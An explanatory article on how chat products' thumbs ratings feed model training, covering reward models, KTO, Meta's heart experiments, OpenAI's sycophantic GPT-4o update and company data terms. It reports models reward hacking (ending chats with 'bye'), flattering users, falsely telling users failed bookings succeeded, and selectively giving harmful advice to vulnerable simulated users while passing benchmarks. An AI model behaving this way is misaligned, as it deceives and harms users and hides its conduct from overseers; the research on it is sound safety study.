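# Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in AI chat products: how they enter model training and how they are governed

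## Rating buttons in chat products and why they matter

AI chat products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini usually show thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons under an answer. A user who clicks one sends the company a rating of that answer, often along with the surrounding conversation. Companies study these ratings to learn where their products fail. They may also train models on them, in which case one person's click can slightly change how a later model answers everyone else.

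### Kinds of rating

A rating is a user's explicit judgement of an answer, given inside the product. The most familiar kind is the thumb, which some products follow with a list of reasons to tick or a box for a comment. Another kind is a choice between two answers. Google's *Feedback*, the policy for AI Studio, a site where developers try out Gemini models, describes showing users two responses to the same prompt side by side and asking which they prefer. ChatGPT does this too. In a post on OpenAI's forum titled *Stupid Feature*, a user quoted the wording: "Which response do you prefer? Your choice will help make ChatGPT better." The user complained that the two answers were sometimes practically identical and sometimes both wrong. The complaint is fair, because a choice ranks one answer above another without showing whether either was good, whereas a thumb grades a single answer.

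Users of Meta AI, Meta's assistant, can press and hold on an answer to leave an emoji reaction, including a heart that Meta calls a Love Reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a training method at Meta around these hearts. They noticed that hearts were concentrated in conversations about recommendations, personal writing and bonding with the AI, and that people often used one to end a chat warmly. A heart therefore probably measures something narrower than whether the answer was good.

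Some products collect ratings of a whole session instead of a single answer. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, sometimes shows a short survey with the question "How is Claude doing this session?" It also has a command for sending a written report along with the full conversation history, including code.

Companies can also infer judgements that users never stated. These implicit signals include whether someone continues the conversation, asks for the answer again, writes an irritated next message or comes back the following day. (Han and colleagues also call hearts "implicit", but people press a heart to express an opinion, so it belongs with the ratings.) Implicit signals are far more plentiful than ratings but harder to interpret. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for them in two public collections of real conversations. In the later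 turns of long conversations, more than half of user messages contained feedback on the previous answer. Nearly all of it was negative, such as rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake or asking for something missing. Praise was rare. The prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, and the researchers found some users praising a model for going along with requests it should have refused. They concluded that simply training towards praised answers and away from criticised ones can make a model worse.

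### What one click can produce

A click on a rating button can produce a label, a stored conversation, and permission to use both. The label is the user's judgement, which can be thumbs-up, thumbs-down, or a preference for the left answer over the right one. People tend to treat the three as one because a thumbs-up or thumbs-down usually produces all of them at once, and the user sees only the label.

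The Claude Code survey is the clearest case of separating a rating from the conversation it refers to, and both from permission to train on them. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, answering the survey records only the rating. Anthropic may then ask separately to look at the session transcript, which it uploads only if the user selects "Yes" and keeps for up to six months. The company adds that neither the survey answers nor the transcripts can be used to train its models.

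When a user gives Claude an ordinary thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic stores the entire related conversation for up to five years, according to the business-customer version of its *Is my data used for model training?*. Anthropic removes the user's and the customer's identifiers (de-linking) before using this feedback record. It may then use the record to analyse its services, do research, study user behaviour and train models. OpenAI attaches a similar permission to ratings in ChatGPT, which applies even to people who have opted out of training, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

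Products also differ in how much of a user's conversation they collect with a rating. Gemini's Keep Activity setting controls whether Google saves a user's chats and uses them to improve its AI. If a user submits feedback with the setting off, the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* still allows Google to collect their last 24 hours of chats as context. A thumbs-down on a recipe in the evening could therefore include a medical question from that morning.

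These statements cover what a company may do, but they don't show that a company trained a particular model on a particular rating.

### Where ratings can enter training

A chat model starts with pretraining. The developer runs a very large body of text through a neural network and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the network is good at predicting what comes next. The resulting model can continue a text but isn't yet much use as an assistant. Further training, on much less data, makes it follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse some requests.

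Preference tuning belongs to this later stage. It makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers people judged good and less likely to give the kinds they judged bad. Often the developer first trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict how favourably people will judge an answer. The chat model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chat model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use a reward model because people can judge only a limited number of answers, while a reward model can score as many as the training run needs.

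In *Who's in Charge?*, a study led from Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give roughly this account of how developers train assistants. They add that developers now also use synthetic examples generated from written descriptions of how a model should behave, though human feedback remains central. But in the research literature, "human feedback" has mostly meant the judgements of paid annotators who follow written guidelines, so a company that reports using it may not be using its customers' thumbs ratings.

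A developer that wants to learn from customers can train a model (a "user-signal model") to predict what a user will do after an answer, such as press thumbs-up. Han and colleagues trained one to predict heart reactions and used it in two different ways.

They first used the predictor for measurement. They ran candidate chat models on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, had the predictor score the answers, and compared the scores with the results when Meta showed each candidate to real users. Across ten versions, the predicted and actual changes in the rate of hearts had a correlation of 0.95. They also checked whether ratings were related to whether people kept using the product. When the share of answers with a heart on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For the same difference in thumbs-up, the odds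 were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down they were 7% lower. These are correlations, and people who were going to stay anyway may simply give more hearts.

In the other use, Han and colleagues trained new versions of Meta's Llama model with a reward that combined the predictor's score with scores for helpfulness and safety, so the hearts influenced the model's weights. This is a documented case of user feedback being used in training, though for experimental versions that Meta tested on live users and not for a named public release.

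Ratings also have uses that fall between measuring a model and training it. Staff can read the conversations behind thumbs-down ratings to find faults. Google's human reviewers look at a subset of Gemini chats, mark poor answers and propose better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. A company can also use ratings to pick out conversations that went well or badly and build a training set from them. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) proposes using the tone of users' messages for this, and thumbs ratings would serve the same purpose.

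Sometimes the conversation is what a company wants and the label hardly matters. Sharma and colleagues wanted to see how often chats with Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions, and whether this had changed between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic doesn't keep ordinary chats for long enough. It does keep rated ones, so the researchers drew a sample of more than 500,000 of those. For the historical trend they had no need to know which way the thumbs pointed. They needed the thumbs only because a thumb had caused Anthropic to hold on to the conversation. (They later looked at the labels as well and found that the risky conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average, an awkward result for anyone planning to train on thumbs.)

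A model changes only when training updates its weights. If a company responds to thumbs-down ratings by fixing a broken button or rewriting the standing instructions that the model receives with each chat, the weights stay the same. A company can also use ratings to decide which model the public gets without training on any rated conversations, by releasing whichever of two finished candidates users rate more highly. A promise not to train on ratings would still allow this.

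### Consumer and business accounts

Whether a conversation can be used for training depends heavily on the type of account. Consumer accounts are those people open for themselves, whether free or paid. They include ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans (OpenAI, *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, 2026) and Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans. OpenAI may train on consumer conversations unless the user opts out, while Anthropic does so when an account setting allows it. The setting that lets a user refuse is called the training opt-out.

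Business accounts cover companies, public bodies and developers who build on the model through an API, which lets their own software send it requests. By default, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic trains on what these customers type or what the model answers. Ratings can be an exception. Anthropic states that if someone on a business plan sends feedback through the thumbs button, it may use the chats for training. An employee can therefore release a work conversation with one click, perhaps without the employer knowing. The owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can prevent this by switching off the buttons for the whole organisation. OpenAI says API customers can opt in to sharing data, for example by giving feedback in its Playground, a test page for these customers.

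### How many people rate

Chat products have more than a billion potential raters. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). The Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October, up by 350 million in a year, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026).

Very few messages in AI chat products receive a rating, according to the figures companies have published. About 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a heart. Nam and colleagues counted thumbs ratings in a coding assistant that Google's own engineers use. Over nine weeks, 372 developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 conversation turns, or 0.6%, and about 2% of conversations included a rating. Neither study measures how often people use thumbs ratings in a consumer chatbot. Meta's figure doesn't include thumbs, and Google's comes from professionals in the middle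 of their work, who have little reason to stop and click.

Satisfied users are especially likely to leave without commenting. In the conversations analysed for *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), only 1.25% of user messages contained positive feedback, because users often stop once they have what they came for. Among Google's engineers, about 7% of turns had a negative tone and 1% had a positive one. These figures describe typed messages, and thumbs ratings may not skew negative in the same way.

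Even if users rate only a tiny share of answers, a large chat product can collect many ratings. If 1.2 billion people each received ten answers a week and rated one in a thousand, the company would collect 12 million ratings every week. Han and colleagues trained a working predictor of what users love on one million examples. A tenth of these had hearts, so at most 100,000 hearts were enough.

### Open to anyone, felt by everyone

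Ratings from a small, self-selected group of users stand in for the views of everyone else. Sharma and colleagues caution that rated conversations differ from ordinary Claude traffic and may contain problems more often. The mix of people who rate can also change over time, and the company may not notice.

Anyone with an account can rate a response. A company that pays annotators can train them, check their work and stop using the careless ones. A user who clicks a thumb may be expert or badly misinformed, and as Nam and colleagues point out, people can be happy with an answer that is subtly wrong or annoyed by a correct one they don't understand. Some users are also trying to get around the model's safeguards. Han and colleagues, who describe user feedback as "occasionally adversarial", found that their predictor of user feedback sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals, since people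 seldom leave a heart on a refusal. Filtering the data barely helped, so they kept the adversarial examples and used a separate safety score to offset them.

A company normally serves one set of weights to a very large number of users, so if training on thumbs ratings goes wrong, it affects even people who have never rated a response or who have opted out of training entirely. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering.

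## How a rating becomes a training signal

A company can use ratings in four ways. It can compare finished models by how users rate them. It can use ratings to choose which conversations or answers to train on. It can train a user-signal model to predict ratings and add that model's score to the reward that guides training. Or it can tune the chat model directly on the rated answers.

Companies can combine these methods. OpenAI used thumbs ratings both to train an update of GPT-4o and to help decide whether to release it, but the combination worked badly.

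### Comparing finished models

In an A/B test, a company gives a new version of its model to a small random group of users, keeps another group on the current version, and compares the two groups' behavior. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a test as a late check before an update to ChatGPT. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use.

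Ratings are so rare that these tests need a lot of traffic. When Han and colleagues tested models on Meta AI's users, each group had a million prompts, and about 1,000 answers in the control group received a heart. One new version raised that number by 9.7%, or about 97 hearts, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 187 extra hearts. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, when one user can give many hearts.

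Han and colleagues suggest using their heart predictor to block weak releases, since it predicted the results of such tests well. They would use it only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because on its own it mostly rewards a positive tone. If a company kept releasing whichever candidate got more hearts, its models would also drift towards that tone, even if it never trained them on hearts.

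### Choosing what to train on

The simplest way to train on ratings is to use them as a filter. The company keeps conversations with a thumbs-up and trains the model to reproduce their answers, a method called supervised fine-tuning. It can discard conversations with a thumbs-down, or have a person or a stronger model write better answers to train on.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate filter that Meta used for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The method, called rejection sampling, starts with a prompt from recent user conversations. A model writes several answers, and a reward model scores them. If the best answer scores above a set threshold, developers add it to the training set and discard the others. They then fine-tune the chat model on that set.

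Ratings can enter at the scoring step. They train a predictor, the user-signal model, which helps to rank new candidate answers. The chat model then learns from an answer that the rater never saw.

Using the predictor as a filter also limits the harm its bias can do. A biased predictor can pick the most ingratiating of several answers, but it can only choose from those an existing model has written. Reinforcement learning limits this harm much less, because training keeps moving the chat model towards whatever the predictor scores highest.

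### Adding predicted ratings to the reward

Training a chat model on a reward model's scores is a form of reinforcement learning. To use ratings in this training, a company needs scores for answers that no user has rated, so it trains a user-signal model to provide them.

The user-signal model takes a conversation and an answer and predicts the probability, p, that the user will press thumbs-up. Its training penalty is −log p if the user pressed it and −log(1 − p) if they did not. For an answer that got a thumbs-up, the penalty is about 0.1 if p was 0.9 and about 2.3 if p was 0.1. Over many examples, training moves the predictions towards what users did.

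Because ratings are rare, developers may rebalance the examples they train on. Han and colleagues, for example, made hearts far more common in the training data than in real traffic. A predictor trained this way can still rank answers, but its scores are well above the true chance that an answer gets a heart.

The developer then adds the prediction to the main reward:

R = r + w · p(thumbs-up)

Here r is the score from the main reward model, which might reflect accuracy and helpfulness, and w is a weight that the developer chooses. Suppose a user asks whether a business plan is ready to show to a bank. One answer points out that the cash-flow forecast leaves out tax. Its r is 0.80, but the user won't enjoy it, so its p is 0.30. The other answer calls the plan impressive and mentions tax only in passing. Its r is 0.70 and its p is 0.60.

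| Weight on predicted thumbs-up (w) | Reward for the correct answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 1/3 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The flattering answer scores higher overall once w exceeds 1/3, which is the gap in quality (0.10) divided by the gap in predicted thumbs (0.30). Each prompt has its own threshold, so as a developer raises w, the flattering answer scores higher on more prompts, starting with those where the quality scores were nearly tied.

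A developer can also cross the threshold without changing w. Suppose the team adds several other signals and halves the weight on r to make room for them. The quality gap shrinks to 0.05, and the flattering answer now wins at any w above 1/6. A thumbs signal that was previously too weak to change which answer wins can now do so, even though its own weight is the same.

### Training on hearts at Meta

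Han and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a real product. They trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, keeping the weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) the same and varying only the weight on predicted hearts. Their setup differed slightly from the formula above because each reward model scored answers to its own set of prompts. They then randomly assigned Meta AI users to the three versions.

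| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The models trained on heart reactions became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and their safety scores slipped. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Answer length hardly changed, so longer answers don't explain the increase.

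People often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. The aggressive version learned this association and began ending conversations that users hadn't finished. When someone typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. This is reward hacking, where a model raises its score by exploiting a feature that often accompanies good answers instead of giving better ones.

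Since the three versions differed only in the weight on hearts, the comparison is good evidence that the heart reward caused these changes. It is weaker evidence that users were better off, because the main measure of success in the live test was the rate of hearts, which the models had been trained to increase. The researchers also found that their predictor was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so the heart score would not have penalized a warm answer for being wrong.

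They propose counting the heart score only when the helpfulness score is high. In the business-plan example, p would matter only if r reached a set minimum.

### CharacterFlywheel: thumbs as a ranking aid

Meta's AI characters product lets users create personas that they or others can chat with. Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions of the model behind it, seven built before the public launch in July 2024 and eight released afterwards. Meta was openly aiming for engagement and measured both its breadth and its depth. Breadth reflects how regularly users engaged at all during a test week, and depth reflects how much the active users engaged.

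A week's engagement can't score an individual answer during training, so the team needed substitutes. It built models to predict five kinds of user behaviour:

- continuing the conversation within ten minutes
- giving a heart
- giving a thumbs-up
- giving a thumbs-down
- leaving written feedback

The main reward instead came from a preference model trained on the choices of paid annotators, who saw two answers and picked the more engaging one. The model scores each answer, and training widens the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. Nie and colleagues preferred annotator data because they could control its quality and mix, whereas user signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering.

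In a small study, models that predicted whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation agreed well with the preference model about which versions were better. But the team found four biases that made these user-signal models unsuitable as a direct reward.

Users tended to rate only the final, concrete answer and not the model's earlier clarifying questions. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings would therefore learn to write a long answer straight away instead of asking what the user meant.

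Users also gave ratings when saying goodbye, when pleasantries and flattery are common. The heart study had the same problem with "bye", and Nie and colleagues link it to ChatGPT's sycophancy.

The ratio of positive to negative ratings varied widely between tasks such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model trained to predict ratings can therefore improve its accuracy by identifying the task, without measuring the quality of the answer.

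Finally, the predictors gave too much weight to the mood of earlier messages. If the user was already happy, the next answer got a high score whether or not it deserved one.

Version 12 was another reason for the team's caution. Before each release, the developers checked how often a reward model scored the new version's answers higher than the old version's. Successful versions usually won 50% to 65% of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% on prompts from user traffic but only 43.7% on prompts from internal traffic, which came from conversations held by staff and contractors. When real users tried it, engagement breadth rose by only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%.

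Nie and colleagues blame overfitting. Training had pushed the chat model towards answers that the reward model scored highly with little basis. They now treat a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between user and internal traffic, as a warning, and report that results were positive again for versions 13 to 15. The failure shows how developers can be misled by a learned reward, but it doesn't isolate the effect of thumbs ratings.

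After this, the team used its predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation only as extra scores for ranking candidate answers in rejection sampling. Thumbs therefore influenced what these characters learned, but indirectly and less than annotators' preferences did.

A model can also pick up habits from the user conversations it trains on, regardless of the ratings. In one experiment, the team removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so the chat model could not earn a higher score by using them. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chat model copied the style of earlier messages in the conversations.

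### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's sycophancy episode is the best-known case of a company using thumbs data to train a named, public model. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By its own account, the new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

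OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published in the days after the rollback, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. It also described thumbs ratings as a normal part of how the company teaches its models to behave. In a longer post on 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believed the ratings had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

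This is the mechanism in the business-plan example, where the correct answer scores lower than the flattering one once the main reward counts for less. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that each change may have played a part. It did not say how much weight the thumbs signal had or give results for a version trained without it. OpenAI's use of thumbs ratings to train this model is documented, but how much they contributed to the flattery is still the company's best guess.

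Before release, the model generally did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, though they didn't flag sycophancy by name and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company released the model on the basis of the evaluations and the A/B test, despite the testers' concerns.

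The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it counted thumbs ratings, among other things, and the model had been trained to earn thumbs-up ratings. If people press thumbs-up for flattery, a more flattering model will do well in the test for the same reason it did well in training. A measurement can expose a bad reward only if it depends on something other than that reward, such as an expert's judgement or a test built to detect flattery.

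OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems, such as deception or an unreliable personality, block a launch even when A/B results were good. It also promised to take hands-on testing more seriously, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. In its April post, OpenAI had also said it was revising how it collects and uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise in either post to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

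OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) reported that the company had "changed how we use feedback" since the rollback, but didn't describe the change. It also said that OpenAI was working on better measures of long-term usefulness and paid attention to whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits are a slower signal than thumbs, and using them could favour some of the same pleasing behaviour, since people at Meta who gave more hearts were also more likely to return.

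### Tuning directly on thumbs

A company can also skip the predictor and train the chat model directly on the rated answers. Popular methods for doing this, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), need pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. ChatGPT's side-by-side choices fit this format, but an ordinary thumbs-up or thumbs-down doesn't, because the user saw only one answer.

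Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed a method for single answers that someone has marked good or bad. The initials stand for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists who found that people judge gains and losses against a reference point. *SLIME* (2026) restates the method as one simple formula for each kind of answer. With thumbs as the labels, the loss, which training tries to make small, is:

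- after a thumbs-up: λ₁ × [1 − σ(β(s − z₀))]
- after a thumbs-down: λ₂ × σ(β(s − z₀))

The quantity s measures how much more likely the model has become to give this answer since KTO training began. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. The reference point z₀ measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point in general. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) equal to 0.5. The developer sets β, which controls how quickly the loss levels off, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂, which determine how much each kind of rating counts. Training minimises the average loss over all rated answers.

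Suppose both weights are 1 and β is 0.1, a common choice. Before training, s and z₀ are zero and every answer has a loss of 0.5. If training raises s to 10 for an answer with a thumbs-up, and z₀ stays at zero, the loss falls to 0.27. For an answer with a thumbs-down, the same rise would increase the loss to 0.73, so training pushes s below zero. Raising s to 10 makes an answer about 22,000 times as likely, which happens in an answer of 200 word-pieces if each piece becomes about 5% more likely.

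Now suppose z₀ has also risen to 10. The loss on the thumbs-up answer goes back to 0.5, so the model has made no progress. Ethayarajh and colleagues explain that, with this reference point, a model can't reduce its loss through indiscriminate changes and has to learn what made the particular answer good. They estimate z₀ by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts. If a model has become more likely to give a popular answer about mortgages even when someone asks about cats, the estimate of z₀ goes up.

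The formula also reduces the effect of some mistaken ratings. When s is very far from z₀ in either direction, σ is nearly flat and the example hardly affects training. A thumbs-up on an answer to which the model assigns very low probability may be a misclick, and KTO gives it almost no weight. But KTO can also give almost no weight to correct ratings that are hard to learn from.

The weights compensate for lopsided ratings. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good examples a total weight of 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones. If a product collects ten thumbs-down for every thumbs-up, each thumbs-up would count 10 to 15 times as much as each thumbs-down. They tested this by discarding 90% of the good examples, and a Llama model with 7 billion parameters still did better than one trained with DPO on the full data. Across models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat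 DPO.

These results come from standard research datasets of preferences, most of which the researchers split into good and bad answers. The paper therefore supports the idea that a developer can train on single verdicts, but it doesn't show that thumbs from a chat product are good enough for this or that any company uses KTO on them. KTO also has no separate score for accuracy, so a thumbs-up for flattery counts as much as one for a correct answer. The only limit on the flattery is that training discourages the model from moving far from its starting version.

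### Noisy feedback from real conversations

Liu and colleagues tried KTO offline, using praise and complaints in saved conversations instead of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The conversations came from two collections, WildChat, gathered from people who used a free chatbot for everyday tasks, and LMSYS, gathered from a site where people compare models.

Praise followed different kinds of prompts in WildChat and LMSYS. In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise were on average the best written, perhaps because users who asked for something specific and difficult were pleased to get it. In LMSYS, they were the worst written, and many came from people trying to get around a model's safeguards. A training method that treats all praise alike would therefore reinforce good behavior with the WildChat data and bad behavior with the LMSYS data. Complaints were a little easier to interpret. Refusals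 made up under 3% of answers in either collection and were no more common before complaints than elsewhere, so most complaints were about poor answers.

The researchers then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral. In some runs, they used KTO to encourage answers that had drawn praise and discourage those that had drawn complaints. In others, a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote new answers for the small models to copy. It did this for randomly chosen conversations and for conversations with complaints, where the researchers sometimes showed it the complaint. The scores below are for training on WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench has longer, harder requests from real users.

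| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers, random conversations | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers, conversations with complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers that used the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

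KTO helped Mistral a good deal but did almost nothing for Vicuna, whose WildBench score fell, and fell further, to 21.3, with feedback from LMSYS. Copying GPT-4o-mini worked better, as expected, since a stronger model was supplying the answers. Among the three runs that copied it, the one that used the complaint did best on the short questions but worst on the harder requests, where ignoring the feedback and choosing conversations at random worked better. One explanation the researchers offer is that WildBench requests are already clear, and a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may stop following plain instructions.

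Some of the noise came from also using GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback. In a hand-labelled sample, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and about four in ten of the messages it flagged contained none. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is clearly meant as feedback, so these results probably understate what a company could learn from its rating buttons.

Random disagreement between raters does less harm than one might expect. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same pairs of answers, then trained one reward model only on unanimous verdicts and another on a single verdict picked at random for each pair. Tested on unanimous verdicts, both models were right about 71% of the time. With enough ratings, individual errors mostly cancel out, but errors that many raters share, such as a liking for flattery, do not, and a model trained on more ratings learns them more reliably.

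### Users who can be manipulated

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a model can earn good ratings by harming the person who gives them. They used simulated users and mostly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. The training used four kinds of conversation, in which users talked about personal problems as if to a therapist, asked for help with a booking, wondered whether to try something harmful, or asked political questions.

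Other language models played the users and rated each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on both groups with KTO, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, but the simulated users couldn't see that. They disliked hearing about errors, so the model began telling them that the booking had gone through. In the therapy conversations, it encouraged drinking, theft and violence when users wanted it to. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a gambling habit, was thinking of selling medication from work. The model praised the plan and told her how to keep anyone from noticing.

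At first, every simulated user was open to this kind of manipulation, which is unrealistic. So the researchers made most of the therapy users reward sensible advice and a small minority reward encouragement. Even when that minority made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and gave them harmful advice, while behaving normally and responsibly with everyone else.

The model received background notes on each user, which described the vulnerable ones as gullible. The result held up even when the researchers replaced this obvious hint with an arbitrary one, the user's favourite colour. In another variant, vulnerable and other users began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the rest. Half the users in these variants were vulnerable, which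 made them easier tests than the one in which only 2% of users were.

This kind of targeting is a particular danger of learning from users. A model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn what pleases annotators on average. In a chat product, the rater is the user in the conversation, and the model may also have a stored memory of them. OpenAI reported that memory had sometimes worsened the effects of sycophancy, though it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

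The simulation can't show how often this would happen in a real product, because the researchers decided in advance that some users would reward harmful answers and chose situations where they expected trouble. They argue that a few real users will rate this way because they like validation, are short-sighted, don't know what the model did behind the scenes, or deliberately want to corrupt it (feedback poisoning). That seems a safe assumption for a product with a billion users. The simulation also can't show whether a company's other rewards would outweigh those few ratings, because it didn't include any other rewards.

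Williams and colleagues tested two defences. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but this filter was good at catching lies and much worse at catching attempts to discourage users. In the booking conversations, the model stopped lying about successful bookings and began talking users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

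Standard tests mostly missed the problem. The manipulative models often scored about the same as the original model on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and there was no difference when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the scores without fixing the behaviour. The researchers conclude that a developer has to examine how the model responds to conversations like the ones it trained on. Outside testers don't normally have those conversations, so they could wrongly judge such a model safe.

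## What company terms allow when a user rates an answer

A company's permission to use rated conversations comes mainly from its terms of service, which are a contract with the user, and its privacy policy, which describes how it handles personal data. Help pages often give more detail. Under these documents, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may train on a conversation the user has rated, even if the user has opted out of training. The companies differ in how much data they collect, how long they keep it and who may read it.

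### When a rating overrides the opt-out

OpenAI warns ChatGPT users on its help site that rating an answer lets the company train on "the entire conversation associated with that feedback", even if they have opted out of training. OpenAI also has a page with the same title on its main website, dated 13 March 2026, where it promises not to train on new conversations once a user has opted out and mentions no exception for ratings in ChatGPT. Someone who read only the March page would reasonably think that opting out protected rated conversations too. The help-site version seems to be newer, because it uses the name ChatGPT Business where the March page uses the older name, ChatGPT Team.

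Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) uses stronger wording. Anthropic "may" train on the conversations of users who haven't opted out, but it "will" train on material from users who have opted out and then give feedback on it. The opt-out also doesn't cover conversations flagged for safety review. On its help page, though, Anthropic writes only that it "may" train on feedback. Even "will" describes a general intention and doesn't show that any rated conversation was used to train a particular Claude model.

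Turning off the Keep Activity setting in the Gemini app works as a training opt-out. Google then doesn't train its AI models on the user's future chats "unless you choose to send Google feedback". When the setting is on, Google may already train on the chats, so a rating adds little to what the company is allowed to do.

Gemini Notebook, formerly NotebookLM, answers questions about documents that the user supplies. According to Google's *What happens when you send feedback*, the company doesn't use notebook content to train its foundational models directly unless the user gives feedback. Users therefore don't need to opt out, but rating an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down removes this default protection.

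It isn't always clear what counts as feedback. OpenAI gives thumbs as an example, not a definition, and doesn't state whether choosing between two answers also lets it use the conversation. *Assume that “How is Claude doing this session?” is a privacy loophole*, an undated blog post from Key Discussions, asks whether starting the next message with "Good job" would count as feedback. Anthropic's definition covers ratings and "ideas and suggestions for improvement", which some ordinary messages contain. But its privacy policy describes the exception as material that users have "explicitly reported", which suggests a deliberate act such as pressing a button.

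### The terms compared

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini app | Gemini Notebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of terms | Help page undated; Terms of Use, 1 January 2026 | Consumer Terms, 8 October 2025; Privacy Policy, 8 July 2026 | 10 August 2026 | Undated |
| May a rating enter training? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it override a training opt-out? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if Keep Activity is off | No opt-out; a rating lifts the default protection |
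| How much conversation? | All of it | All of it | The conversation, plus the last 24 hours of chats if Keep Activity is off | Prompts and outputs, plus any Gemini chats in the notebook |
| Files and connected data | Silent on files | "Any content", but not raw connector data | Uploads and Connected Apps data | Sources and uploads |
| Retention | Silent | Up to 5 years | Up to 3 years | Up to 3 years |
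| De-linking | Silent | Before Anthropic uses the record | Reviewed records are kept apart from the account | Before reviewers see the record |
| Human review | Silent on ratings | By a small number of staff | By trained teams | By trained teams |
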